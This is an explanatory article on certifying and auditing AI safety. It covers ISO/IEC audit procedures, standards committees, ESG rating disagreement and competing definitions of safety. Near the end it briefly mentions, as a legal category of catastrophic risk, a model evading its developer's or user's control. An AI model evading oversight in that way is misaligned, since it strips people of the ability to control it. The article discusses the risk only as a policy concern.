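# Third-party certification and auditing of AI safety

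## How a certificate is produced and why AI developers might want one

In third-party certification, an independent body checks a company or product against a set of written requirements, called a *standard*, and issues a public statement if it passes. Shoppers look for the Energy Star label on a refrigerator, and purchasing departments ask suppliers for a certificate in quality management. Since the late 2010s, governments, engineering associations and researchers have tried to extend certification to artificial intelligence, including to whether an AI system, or the company that trains it, is safe. A *certification scheme* consists of a standard plus the rules for checking against it and for granting and withdrawing certificates. The organisation that controls a scheme is its *scheme owner*.

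A developer knows far more about its AI system than anyone else does, and the case for certification starts from this difference. The developer knows which tests its staff ran, which they skipped and what they found. A hospital that buys the system, an insurer that covers the hospital and a ministry that decides whether to permit the system's use see very little of this.

In "The Market for 'Lemons'" (1970), the economist George Akerlof used the example of used cars to describe what can happen to a market when sellers know more about quality than buyers do. Suppose half the cars on sale are sound, each worth $10,000 to a buyer and $9,000 to its owner, and the other half are lemons, worth $4,000 to a buyer. A sensible buyer who can't tell them apart offers no more than the average, $7,000. Owners of sound cars refuse that price and withdraw, buyers realise that mostly lemons remain, and the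 price falls towards $4,000. A developer that spends heavily on safety has the same problem if customers can't tell its product from one whose maker spent nothing. A credible outside check would let it recover some of that spending. The analogy is imperfect because the buyer of a lemon bears the loss himself, while much of the harm from an unsafe AI system could fall on people who never bought it, so customers may be willing to pay much less for safety than it is worth.

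Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021), in *AI Certification*, applied this reasoning to AI and separated two kinds of hidden quality. *Credence attributes* can be detected only over many observations or at great cost. For example, one customer will struggle to notice that a system treats one group of applicants worse than another, but an organisation that gathers data from many uses can detect it. *Potemkin attributes*, such as how thoroughly the developer tested a system before release, can't be observed from outside however long anyone watches. Much of what people mean by AI safety is of this second kind, so a certifier has to inspect the company from the inside.

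### One certificate from start to finish

A company that makes AI software for hospitals might want a certificate for the way it manages risk, perhaps against ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. ISO and IEC, the two organisations through which national bodies agree on international standards, also publish ISO/IEC 17021-1, the rulebook for anyone who certifies management systems. The Philippine accreditation bureau has turned that rulebook into a list of questions that show the procedure step by step, the *Assessment Checklist for ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 + ISO/IEC 17021-3:2017* (2021).

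The company applies to a certification body, the organisation that will audit it and issue the certificate, and pays its fees. In the application, the company states which sites and activities the certificate should cover, which work it has contracted out, and whether a consultant helped set up its management system. The certification body considers whether it is competent to do the job and whether anything threatens its impartiality. It may decline the application but must give reasons.

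The audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors read the company's documents, talk to its staff and judge whether it is ready for stage 2, partly by checking whether it already conducts internal audits. In stage 2, they visit the company's premises to interview people, watch work in progress and read records to see whether staff do what the documents prescribe. The company agrees to the dates beforehand, learns the auditors' names and may object to any of the auditors. The auditors see only a sample, and they must tell management at the closing meeting that this leaves some uncertainty.

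When the company's practice falls short of a requirement, the auditors record a *nonconformity* and their evidence for it. They must not suggest a cause or remedy, presumably because they would then be assessing their own advice at the next visit. The company finds the cause and proposes a correction. If the nonconformity is major, the certification body has to verify that the correction works before it grants the certificate, but for a minor one it can accept a plan. If it cannot verify the correction of a major nonconformity within six months of the end of stage 2, it has to repeat stage 2. The auditors then recommend whether to grant the certificate, and other people at the certification body decide.

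The certificate lists the company, the standard, the activities and sites in scope, and the expiry date. Outsiders can normally ask the certification body whether a certificate is valid and what it covers. The audit report stays confidential unless the company publishes it, so outsiders learn that the company passed but not by how much.

A certificate normally runs for three years. The auditors return at least once a year, and they conduct a recertification audit of the whole system before the three years are up. The yearly surveillance visits are less extensive. Unless the auditors find a serious problem, the lead auditor's positive conclusion is enough to maintain the certificate, without a separate decision-maker. Between visits, the company must report changes that could affect its management system, such as a new owner or a major change in its processes, and auditors can come at short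 notice to investigate a complaint. This schedule suits a factory better than an AI developer, which may release several models between two visits. The checklist's examples of changes to report do not include a new model, although one would count if it altered the management system.

If the company persistently or seriously fails to meet the requirements, or refuses to let the auditors in, the certification body suspends the certificate, usually for no more than six months. If the company still has not fixed the problem, the certification body withdraws the certificate or narrows the range of activities it covers. After a withdrawal, the company must stop advertising that it is certified.

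Accreditation bodies, such as the ANSI National Accreditation Board in the United States, assess certification bodies for competence, consistency and impartiality, according to ANSI's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015*. It is harder to say whether they can yet judge AI auditors. Accreditation bodies also evaluate one another. Since 1 January 2026, a single worldwide association, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026), has overseen the arrangement under which they accept each other's results. It replaced two older associations.

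### Who checks, and what to call it

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the official vocabulary, distinguishes three kinds of check by who performs them. A *first-party* check is one that the provider of a product performs itself or hires an outside firm to perform under its control, as when a consultancy tests a model under the developer's direction. A *second-party* check comes from someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a bank that audits its software supplier. ISO/IEC also counts regulators as second parties because they protect users, though most people would call them third parties. A *third-party* check comes from a body that is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product. People who write about AI are often less strict, using "audit", "evaluation" and "certification" interchangeably and calling any outsider a "third party".

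The words for what a checker does differ as well. In the table, "evaluation" follows AI usage and corresponds to what ISO/IEC calls testing.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Measuring what a model does, by a set procedure | Testers give a model 100 hacking tasks and report that it completed 30 |
| Audit | Gathering evidence and comparing it with requirements fixed in advance | An auditor checks whether the developer ran the hacking tests that its policy prescribes |
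| Attestation | Issuing a statement that someone or something meets the requirements | The developer publishes a signed statement that it followed its policy |
| Certification | Attestation by a third party about a product, process, person or organisation | A certification body issues a certificate for the developer's risk management |
| Accreditation | Attestation by a third party that a checking body is competent and impartial | A national accreditation body approves the certification body |

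The difference between an evaluation and an audit matters most for AI safety. An evaluation might find that a model completed 30 of 100 hacking tasks. That is a useful measurement, but an auditor has nothing to compare it with until someone decides how many is too many and puts that limit in a standard. Under ISO/IEC's definition, an attestation such as a certificate conveys assurance but carries no legal promise of its own, so it is not a guarantee.

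Certificates also differ in what their standards cover. A *management-system standard* covers how an organisation runs its processes. A factory can be certified to ISO 9001, the common standard for quality management, while making a mediocre product, as long as it makes the product in a controlled way. A *product standard* covers the product itself, as when Underwriters Laboratories certifies an appliance for electrical and fire safety. An *outcome standard* sets a required result but not how to achieve it. Energy Star comes close to this, since it rates appliances on how efficiently they use energy. For an AI developer, a management-system standard would cover whether the company assesses risks before each release, a product standard whether a particular model resists particular attacks, and an outcome standard whether serious incidents stay below an agreed level.

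A company can easily present one kind of certificate as another. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a company may not put its management-system mark on a product or use it in any way that suggests the product is certified. An AI developer whose risk management has passed an audit therefore cannot properly call its chatbot "certified safe".

Good processes may still lead to good results. Cihon and colleagues cite research on ISO 14001, the environmental counterpart of ISO 9001. Certified companies were more likely to have real environmental management in place, and those that did had better environmental performance. These are correlations, and they may partly reflect that well-run companies are more likely to apply for certification.

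Even a well-established standard changes slowly. ISO announced that the new edition of ISO 9001 was published on September 16, 2026, according to NSF's *ISO 9001:2026 published on September 16, 2026*. NSF expects companies certified against the 2015 edition to have about three years to switch, which is a long time in AI.

### What a developer might gain

*Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), by CDEI, then the British government's data ethics unit, drew on interviews with experts in fields from aerospace to bioethics. It found that companies seek certification for two reasons. In fields such as nuclear safety and medical devices, they need certificates to show that they comply with legal requirements. Elsewhere, they want an advantage over their competitors. Certification was among the last parts of governance to mature in every field CDEI looked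 at, after principles, standards and methods of checking.

Market demand for AI certification looked limited at first, according to the Certification Working Group's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024). The group consisted of academics, auditors and company staff, and was convened partly by the University of Toronto. Without a sign of demand, auditors will not invest in building certification schemes and developers will not prepare for them. The group also complained that early AI management standards did not make clear whether their aim was safety, trustworthiness, efficiency or profit. It thought governments should decide this because standards committees lack the legitimacy to do so.

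### How the idea reached AI governance

In an early survey, Cihon and colleagues described seven certification programmes and proposals, using public documents and three interviews, and found little certification taking place. Malta's government had opened a scheme for AI systems in the summer of 2020 but had received no applications. Australia's Chief Scientist had proposed a "Turing Certification" in 2018, which nobody had enacted. The one large success was Finland's Elements of AI, which had over 500,000 sign-ups, but it certifies people who have completed an introductory course.

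They also graded the types of programme by feasibility, accuracy and fitness for purpose. The grades are their own judgement and not entirely consistent. For example, they rated the accuracy of third-party certification of AI systems as medium in the text but high in the summary table. They also described two ways in which certification fails. In *symbol-substance decoupling*, a company holds the certificate without doing what the standard requires. In *means-ends decoupling*, it does everything the standard requires, but the problem that prompted the standard remains. They doubted that certifying an AI system of human-level intelligence or above would be useful, because people might be powerless to make the necessary corrections. Certification would have to happen while such a system was still in development.

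The next push came from interest in catastrophic risk. In May 2023 Karnofsky (2023), in *Seeking (Paid) Case Studies on Standards*, offered at least $75 an hour, funded by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, for studies of standards in other industries. He had in mind a standard under which a company would test whether a model can do some dangerous thing and, if it can, would not deploy it until specified protections were in place. Companies might sign up because they agreed with the rules, because employees or investors wanted them to, for good publicity or a stronger defence in court, or to draw their competitors into the same commitments. Some would expect regulation anyway and prefer it to build on a workable standard. He hoped that if enough companies joined, they would face less pressure to release a risky model before a rival did.

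Karnofsky looked to other industries because standards are hard to design from first principles and usually take a long time to mature, and AI might not allow that time. He asked for studies of failures as well as successes, and gave the credit-rating agencies as an example. His own short study, of farm animal welfare, had already found several competing standards. Some codified what most farms did anyway and had almost universal membership, while stricter ones run by welfare charities had fewer members. The project produced several dozen studies, and in 2024 he published a list of those he had permission to share, *Case studies on social-welfare-based standards in various industries*, without the general reflections he had hoped to write.

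One commenter on the original call objected that, while people in many industries broadly agree on how to verify that something is safe, nobody knows how to do this for a sufficiently powerful AI system, and experts disagree about what evidence would be enough. The case studies cannot resolve this objection. A member of the committee drafting standards for the EU's AI Act replied that if experts cannot agree on any method for verifying a system, the standard will offer no way to comply, and the developer cannot sell the system. That answer is persuasive where compliance is compulsory, although the same person conceded that the Act leaves developers some other routes to market. It is much less persuasive for a voluntary scheme, since a developer that cannot get a certificate can go without one or look for a less demanding scheme.

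AI safety certification could fragment into schemes that set different requirements for the same quality and do not recognise one another's certificates, letting developers choose the one most likely to pass them. A certificate could work as a signal, a costly and visible act from which outsiders can learn something true about safety, or developers could adopt standards symbolically and carry on as before. There could also be business-case drift, in which winning contracts and reassuring investors gradually replace protecting the public as the purpose of the standard.

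## Who writes the standards

The people who draft a standard largely decide how demanding the certificate is. Most work in one of three settings. In a consensus committee, national standards bodies send experts to negotiate a text. In a multi-stakeholder body, companies, charities and others join directly and share control. In the third setting, a single organisation writes and owns the standard.

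| | Consensus committee | Multi-stakeholder body | Single private owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | ISO and IEC's committee on AI | Forest Stewardship Council | A charity's code for farm animal welfare |
| Who may sit | Experts appointed by national standards bodies | Organisations and individuals that join | Whoever the owner invites |
| Who votes | National bodies | Members, sometimes in separate groups | The owner |
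| Who pays for participation | Mostly the experts' employers | Members and donors | The owner |
| Time needed | 18 to 36 months at ISO | No fixed schedule | As long as the owner likes |

The ISO figure comes from *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (Roberts and Ziosi, 2025), for which two Oxford researchers interviewed 50 experts on AI standards. Much of the time goes into reaching consensus, which ISO and IEC define as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. Consensus doesn't require unanimity. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a standards body in which civil society groups make up 15% of participants and most of them object to a proposal. The body can still declare consensus if nearly everyone else supports the proposal and it has made a genuine effort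 to resolve the objections.

Some multi-stakeholder bodies have voting rules to prevent this. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, divides its votes equally between environmental, social and economic members, so business cannot outvote the others. Mueller and Yoo suggest a similar system for AI that would require consensus within each group.

Without such rules, direct membership can favour large companies. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, lets companies join directly. In 2022 the European Commission complained that some multinationals had acquired more votes there than the bodies representing all stakeholders (Hennessy and Mügge, 2026, *European standardization in flux*). That year the EU changed the law so that only national standards bodies can decide on standards the Commission has requested.

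A single owner avoids these quarrels and can move much faster. AI developers' own safety frameworks, which set out how each company will test its models for dangerous abilities, are single-owner standards. The drawback is that the owner can loosen the standard, as well as tighten it, without asking anyone.

### What happened in other industries

In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli studied ISO, IEC and the International Accounting Standards Board, which writes financial reporting rules. They surveyed businesses in several countries and industries to find out whose interests the rules reflected. Economic size mattered less than they might have expected. Firms had more influence when their national standards body gave them timely information and presented a single national position. European countries, where a single body usually heads the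 national system, did this better than the United States, where many private standards organisations compete.

A survey of managers measures how much influence they believe they had, which may differ from how much of the text they changed. Büthe and Mattli's comparison is also mainly transatlantic. Later researchers have paid more attention to China's growing presence in ISO and IEC, although Hennessy and Mügge also cite work finding that Europe and North America still have more influence over digital standards.

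*Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020), a report by the American non-profit MSI Integrity, reviewed 40 international multi-stakeholder initiatives that set standards for business conduct. It drew on about a decade of research and covered areas including how the initiatives were governed, monitored companies and handled complaints. It concluded that they could be useful for dialogue but were not effective at holding companies to account or protecting people harmed by companies. Civil society groups had seats but not equal power, and workers and local communities were mostly missing from the governing bodies.

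The review had no comparison group, so it can't show how workers would have fared without these initiatives. Some initiatives also set out to encourage discussion and never promised enforcement. Both points matter for judging impact, but they don't affect the finding about power. An AI standards body could likewise invite civil society to take part and still leave the important decisions to companies.

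### The international committee on AI

ISO and IEC write their AI standards in a joint subcommittee called SC 42. By Hennessy and Mügge's count, in November 2025 it had 51 participating countries and 26 observers, and had published or was preparing 82 standards. Each participating country has one vote.

Despite this formal equality, participants differ greatly in how much effort they put in. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that rich countries send far larger delegations and that members from the Global South often abstain. Small companies and civil society groups are also scarce, because taking part requires so much time and money. One interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the procedures. Another said that Big Tech companies pay people to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five.

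Some interviewees also said that large technology companies place experts in several national committees at once. If so, one company can help shape the positions of several countries before any of them votes. This complicates Büthe and Mattli's account, in which a strong national body represents its own firms' views abroad. If a multinational has staff in many delegations, it doesn't need its home country to present a unified position.

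Public-interest groups have no right to a place on these committees. According to Hennessy and Mügge, some ISO and IEC committees have turned down the European trade union confederation, an environmental coalition and a body representing small businesses when they asked to take part.

Several leading AI developers, including OpenAI, were largely absent from the formal standards committees, according to Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees. The companies had no tradition of taking part and little reason to learn how. They preferred newer organisations such as the Frontier Model Forum, an alliance of leading AI companies that publishes technical reports and recommended practices.

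### The committee behind the EU's AI Act

The EU has given standards committees a larger role. Its AI Act sets general requirements for providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The Commission then asks the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to supply the technical detail. Their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts a *harmonised standard* and puts it out for comment in the Enquiry stage. National bodies then normally approve it in a Formal Vote. The Commission checks the text against the Act and, if it is satisfied, publishes a reference in the EU's Official Journal. A provider who follows the standard is then presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Providers may comply in other ways, but they do not get that presumption.

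The drafting has been slow. CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 in June 2021, and the Commission finalised its first request in May 2023. When Commission officials reviewed all the draft harmonised standards in February 2025, they found problems with their level of detail and how they fitted together. Adam Leon Smith, who writes a newsletter on the subject, blamed the delay on the complexity of the work, the standards organisations' limited resources and the effort of reaching agreement in an exceptionally large and diverse committee. Parts of the Act also had no counterpart in existing international standards.

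JTC 21 could not fill the gap by adopting the existing AI management standard, ISO/IEC 42001. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, the European Commission said it had judged that standard unsuitable for the Act's quality management requirement. The standard and the Act define risk differently and set different goals for the management system. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore doesn't create a presumption of compliance with the Act's requirement.

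In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC assigned a small group to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also decided to skip the Formal Vote for standards with a positive Enquiry. Comments received during the Enquiry would then have to wait for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), which described the change as exceptional and temporary. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members warned it could undermine consensus. Hennessy and Mügge call the measures unprecedented, and say that if the Commission pressed for them, it went well beyond its remit. The Commission has said that it urged the two organisations to deal with the delay, but not that it asked for this particular remedy.

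The first result was EN 18286, a standard for quality management. CEN-CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* lists it as applicable from 14 October 2026. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law known as the Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The private committee's delay in producing the standards was among the main arguments for postponement.

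### Who sits on it

JTC 21 has over 1,000 experts, but outsiders can't find out who they work for. The membership list gives only the national body that appointed each expert, and the code of conduct restricts what participants may reveal about one another. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the work.

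The Commission answered by citing the results of a questionnaire that the committee's task group on inclusiveness had launched in March 2025. According to the results, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts. This is the best figure available, and it counts against the simplest version of the complaint. However, "independents" could include consultants with corporate clients. Corporate Europe Observatory wants such consultants to disclose those clients. The figure also does not show who does the drafting. The European Ombudsman thanked the Commission for its detailed answers but considered that important issues remained, including the lack of public access to agendas, minutes and the committee's composition.

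Some public-interest groups lead parts of the standards work. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller companies, chairs the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The trade union confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness. The EU helps fund this work with grants averaging €1.37 million a year to the consumer organisation ANEC and €366,000 a year to the trade unions, but the grants have to cover all their work on standards, not just AI.

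The Commission has influence too. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as non-voting observers, and it can refuse to publish a reference to a standard. It can also write its own specifications, although in February 2026 it had no plans to do so.

### The American framework

The best-known American text is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, published in January 2023 after about 18 months of workshops and public comment. The framework is voluntary and divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It has no pass mark, so a certifier would first need to turn it into specific requirements.

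NIST takes comments on its AI Risk Management Framework from anyone, but no committee votes on the final text. This makes the framework quicker to produce and easier for a new administration to change. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan instructed NIST to revise it and remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. To change an ISO standard, an administration would have to persuade other countries' standards bodies.

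NIST has also tried to make the formal committees faster and more open. In a pilot project, it collects comments from a wide range of people on preliminary "zero drafts", which it then submits to the committees. Some civil society groups told Roberts and Ziosi that only full participation would give them meaningful influence.

### Are private committees good enough?

Mueller and Yoo, of the University of Pennsylvania's law school, make the strongest case for relying on private consensus standards. They claim only that such standards compare well with the regulation governments can actually deliver. The people who build AI systems understand them better than officials do, and public agencies struggle to compete for staff with employers who pay new AI PhDs as much as $800,000. Private bodies can also react sooner. European officials spent over a year on a draft AI Act that assumed each system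 would have a particular use, and lawmakers had to overhaul it after ChatGPT appeared. Companies can drop a bad voluntary standard for a better one, but a bad legal requirement binds everyone until somebody amends it. Private standards can also spread across borders more easily than laws.

Mueller and Yoo take the danger of industry capture seriously but point out that companies also lobby legislatures and regulators. Chip makers, model developers and firms that build applications want different things, which makes it harder for industry to act together. Mueller and Yoo expect companies that choose weak standards to face bad publicity, lawsuits and the threat of stricter regulation.

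JTC 21's record does not support the argument about speed. Its first harmonised standard took about 38 months from the Commission's request in May 2023, about as long as the AI Act itself took from proposal in April 2021 to adoption in June 2024. Mueller and Yoo could fairly reply that they have a market-driven process in mind, not a committee working to a government's order and under its legal checks.

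The internet is a better example for Mueller and Yoo. In the 1980s ISO designed a set of network standards in advance, with the backing of many governments. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which anyone could join, instead tested working software before it approved a standard, and its protocols won. But this history favors standards written by engineers who test things over those written by ISO, whose committee now writes many of the AI standards. Roberts and Ziosi add that companies had a commercial reason to agree on internet protocols, because networks that follow different rules can't connect. AI safety standards lack this advantage, because a model that has skipped a safety test still works for the customer who buys it. Mueller and Yoo admit that some AI standards, such as those on bias, will cost companies money without an immediate benefit.

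The argument from expertise is also weaker than it looks, at least for the most advanced models. If OpenAI and several of its competitors rarely attend, the formal committees lack many of the people with the relevant knowledge. Bad publicity can restrain companies only if journalists and campaigners can tell a weak standard from a strong one, which is hard when the text is technical and harder still when the minutes are not public.

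Critics of the committees object that unelected experts, many of them employed by companies, are settling political questions. How much bias to tolerate in a hiring system, for example, is a question about fairness as much as engineering. Under a rule of thumb in American discrimination law, a group's selection rate is suspect if it falls below four-fifths of the most favoured group's rate. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that a system built to that rule would be illegal in Britain.

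The evidence supports part of this objection. Large companies can pay for far more hours of standards work than anyone else, and can be present in several delegations. But no study has shown that they hold most of the seats in JTC 21, and neither Roberts and Ziosi nor Hennessy and Mügge trace a particular clause in an AI standard to a company's pressure. Closed meetings make that kind of research very difficult, so the lack of proof is only weak evidence that companies lack such influence. Publishing the names of experts' employers and clients would help settle the matter at little expense.

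Wider participation may also slow committees down. Some interviewees told Roberts and Ziosi that newcomers who could not attend regularly would reopen questions the committee had nearly settled. Paying newcomers to attend consistently could prevent these delays.

### Standards take years and models take months

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, GPT-4o in May 2024, the full version of its reasoning model o1 in December 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025. An ISO committee that started a three-year project when GPT-4 came out would have finished in March 2026, three major releases later. Even an 18-month project started at GPT-4o's release would have ended in November 2025, after GPT-5 came out.

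A requirement to test before release, keep records and name a responsible manager applies to GPT-5 as well as it did to GPT-4. Detailed technical limits become outdated much faster. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used at least 10²⁵ calculations. Mueller and Yoo observe that newer methods can make a model more capable by having it compute for longer when it answers, without more computation in training. They use this to argue against legislation, but a standards committee that had picked the same number would have had the same problem.

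ISO and IEC can speed up standardisation through fast-track procedures or by letting an outside organisation submit a finished specification for approval. Roberts and Ziosi think these routes are still slow compared with the pace of AI and allow less scrutiny, which makes capture easier. NIST has also warned, in a plan that Mueller and Yoo quote, that a standard developed before the science supports it may turn out "unhelpful, counterproductive, or even technically incoherent".

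Roberts and Ziosi propose dividing standards work into what they call *trailing-edge* and *leading-edge* issues. Formal bodies such as ISO should keep to trailing-edge issues, which people already understand fairly well, and write general standards for processes and management. More agile organisations should handle leading-edge issues, such as how to test the newest models, and publish detailed specifications that they can revise quickly. An ISO standard might then require a developer to test for dangerous abilities, while an industry group or a government AI safety institute specifies the tests.

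This is sensible as far as timing goes, and it fits what the committees have managed to produce. The evidence is narrower than the title suggests, because Roberts and Ziosi studied standards for fairness in language models, and they say the case may not generalise. Fairness is unusually contested. People may find it easier to agree that a model should not help someone build a biological weapon, but a committee could still struggle to write a standard for this because the testing methods are less mature.

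Their proposal also moves the problem of capture to another body. A general standard that requires a developer to assess risks and keep them acceptable can stay unchanged for years because it leaves the difficult decisions to that body. If it is the Frontier Model Forum, the companies under examination would choose the tests. Government institutes would be more independent, but Roberts and Ziosi found that their links with the standards committees were weak.

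## The lack of an agreed definition of safety

Before an auditor can check whether an AI developer is safe, somebody has to define safety. A *core definition* is a shared statement of what a certified quality means. Lenders have one for creditworthiness, based on the probability that a borrower will default. People who judge whether companies behave responsibly have no definition as clear, and researchers have measured how much their judgments differ.

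### Thirty-seven definitions of responsibility

Dahlsrud (2008), in *How corporate social responsibility is defined*, compared 37 definitions of the term. He sorted their wording into five dimensions: the environment, society, the economy, stakeholders (such as a company's staff and customers) and voluntariness (doing more than the law requires). He then counted how often each came up. The definitions were largely consistent. Dahlsrud concluded that people were confused less about how to define corporate social responsibility than about what it means in a particular situation.

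Two managers may agree, for example, that a responsible company looks after its workers, but disagree about whether a factory that pays the legal minimum wage is responsible. An auditor who visits the factory has to settle that question, and a definition that merely mentions workers isn't enough to do so.

Dahlsrud's method may also make the agreement look closer than it was. It counts two definitions as similar if both mention the environment, even if one author means carbon emissions and the other means litter. Eight years later, *Zeitgeist or chameleon* (Sarkar and Searcy, 2016) still described the concept as hampered by problems, with some critics calling it a chameleon.

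### How far the raters disagree

Since the 1980s, rating agencies have sold investors scores for companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) conduct. These scores have no pass mark, so they aren't certificates, but the agencies work much as certifiers do, deciding which kinds of conduct count, gathering evidence and publishing a verdict. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies: KLD, Sustainalytics, Moody's ESG, S&P Global, Refinitiv and MSCI. Its main analysis covered 924 companies that all six had rated in 2014.

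They calculated the correlation between each pair of ratings. A correlation of 1 would mean that two agencies' scores rise and fall exactly together, and 0 would mean no such pattern. The correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. The agencies agreed no more closely on the three separate parts of ESG, where the average was 0.53 for the environment, 0.42 for social conduct and only 0.30 for governance. A company in Sustainalytics' top 10% could be below average according to another agency, so investors looking for the most responsible companies would get quite different lists from different agencies.

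Berg and colleagues calculated a correlation of 0.99 between credit ratings from different agencies, using data published in 1998 and converting letter grades to numbers. They offer the figure only as an illustration. Besides the missing definition, they point to other differences between credit and ESG ratings that may contribute to the gap. Financial reporting has converged over the past century, while ESG reporting is young and often voluntary, so ESG agencies start with worse data. Companies also pay for their own credit ratings, whereas investors pay for ESG ratings. ESG agencies therefore disagree even though the companies they rate cannot shop around for a generous rating.

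Close agreement doesn't make ratings right, either. Credit-rating agencies gave high grades to mortgage securities that collapsed in the financial crisis of 2008.

### Scope, measurement and weight

Berg and colleagues also sorted the six agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as water, lobbying and labour practices. This let them separate three causes of the disagreement.

*Scope* is the set of things an agency looks at. If one agency counts lobbying and another ignores it, their ratings can differ even when they agree about everything else. Only ten of the 64 categories appeared in all six ratings, and some agencies had no indicator for taxes. Differences in scope accounted for 38% of the disagreement.

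*Measurement* is how an agency judges something it has decided to look at. One agency might judge labour practices by how many employees leave, and another by how many labour cases end up in court. Such differences accounted for 56% of the disagreement between the agencies' ratings. The agencies disagreed even about facts on the public record. Their scores for whether a company's chief executive also chairs its board had a correlation of 0.59. On lobbying, companies that scored well with Sustainalytics tended to score badly with Moody's.

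*Weight* is how much each category counts towards the total. KLD's three most important categories were climate risk, product safety and executive pay, none of which was in Moody's top three. Even so, differences in weight accounted for only 6% of the disagreement.

The split depends on how broadly the researchers drew their categories. With 26 broader categories, the share due to measurement rose to 60%. If they had matched only identical indicators, the agencies would have had nothing in common, and all the disagreement would have counted as scope. A different statistical method made scope as important as measurement, though weight still mattered little. The safest reading is that scope and measurement both matter a great deal. A core definition that only lists topics would address scope but not measurement.

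Part of that problem was a halo effect, in which an agency that gave a company a good score in one category tended to give it good scores in the others. This effect explained about 15% of the variation in category scores. It may arise because analysts specialise in companies rather than topics. An AI auditor could have the same problem if it sends a single team to examine everything a developer does.

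### How two sound schemes can disagree

Suppose auditors score two AI developers out of 100 in three areas: safeguards against misuse by customers, security against theft of the model, and control over how the company's own staff and systems use its models, including unreleased ones.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse safeguards | 90 | 60 |
| Security | 60 | 70 |
| Control of internal use | 30 | 80 |
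| Average of the first two | 75 | 65 |
| Average of all three | 60 | 70 |

A scheme that covers only misuse and security gives A 75 and B 65. A scheme that also covers internal use gives A 60 and B 70. If both schemes set the pass mark at 70, the first certifies only A and the second only B, although the auditors agree on the score for each area.

That is a difference in scope, but a change in weights can reverse the order again. If the second scheme gives misuse safeguards 60% of the weight and the other areas 20% each, A leads by 72 to 66. The method of measurement can also change the order. Suppose the first scheme's auditors test misuse safeguards with a fixed list of harmful requests, while a rival scheme gives skilled attackers a week to get past them. If A's misuse score is 90 under the first scheme but 50 under the rival scheme, and B's is 60 under both, B leads under the rival scheme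 by 65 to 55 on misuse and security alone.

The order can flip in the first two ways only because A and B have different strengths. If B were ahead in every area, it would rank first whichever areas a scheme chose and however it weighted them. Among real developers, one careful company could turn out to be ahead in every area. The choice of scheme would then matter less for ranking developers, but it could still affect which of them pass.

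Berg and colleagues expect disagreement between raters to weaken companies' incentives to improve. A company that gets conflicting ratings may invest less in improvement, or its chief executive may aim for a good score from one agency and neglect whatever that agency does not rate. They infer these effects rather than measure them, but the reasoning applies easily to AI developers. Under the first scheme, Developer A gains nothing by fixing its internal controls, which are by far its weakest area.

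### What AI documents mean by safety

People who write about AI use "safety" to mean at least four things. The first is preventing *catastrophic risks*, such as a model helping somebody make a biological weapon. The second is preventing *bias* and protecting *rights*, which fails when a hiring system rejects too many women. The third is *reliability*, meaning that a system does its job correctly, as when medical software recommends the right dose. The fourth is *security*, meaning that attackers can't steal a model or tamper with it.

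A system can have one of these qualities and lack another. For example, a hospital's software could recommend the right dose every time but run on a model that would also help a terrorist. The terms can also be ambiguous. "Cybersecurity" may refer to protecting a model from hackers or to preventing the model from hacking others, so two schemes could both list it but examine different things.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers who follow the code's safety chapter must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They must also look for other risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. According to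 ALLAI (2025), a Dutch responsible-AI organisation, examples range from major accidents to harm to democratic processes. Bias could therefore count, but only if the developer identifies it as a systemic risk. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk and doesn't cover AI systems, so a hospital that bought a diagnostic product would learn little about it from a developer's compliance with the chapter.

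Illinois has taken a narrower approach in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), where the duties on large developers centre on "catastrophic risk". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the definition as virtually identical to those of California and New York. In California's law, a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. Biased hiring software does not meet this test. Developers' safety frameworks must nevertheless cover cybersecurity and the risks of internal use, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL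 SB0315* (2026).

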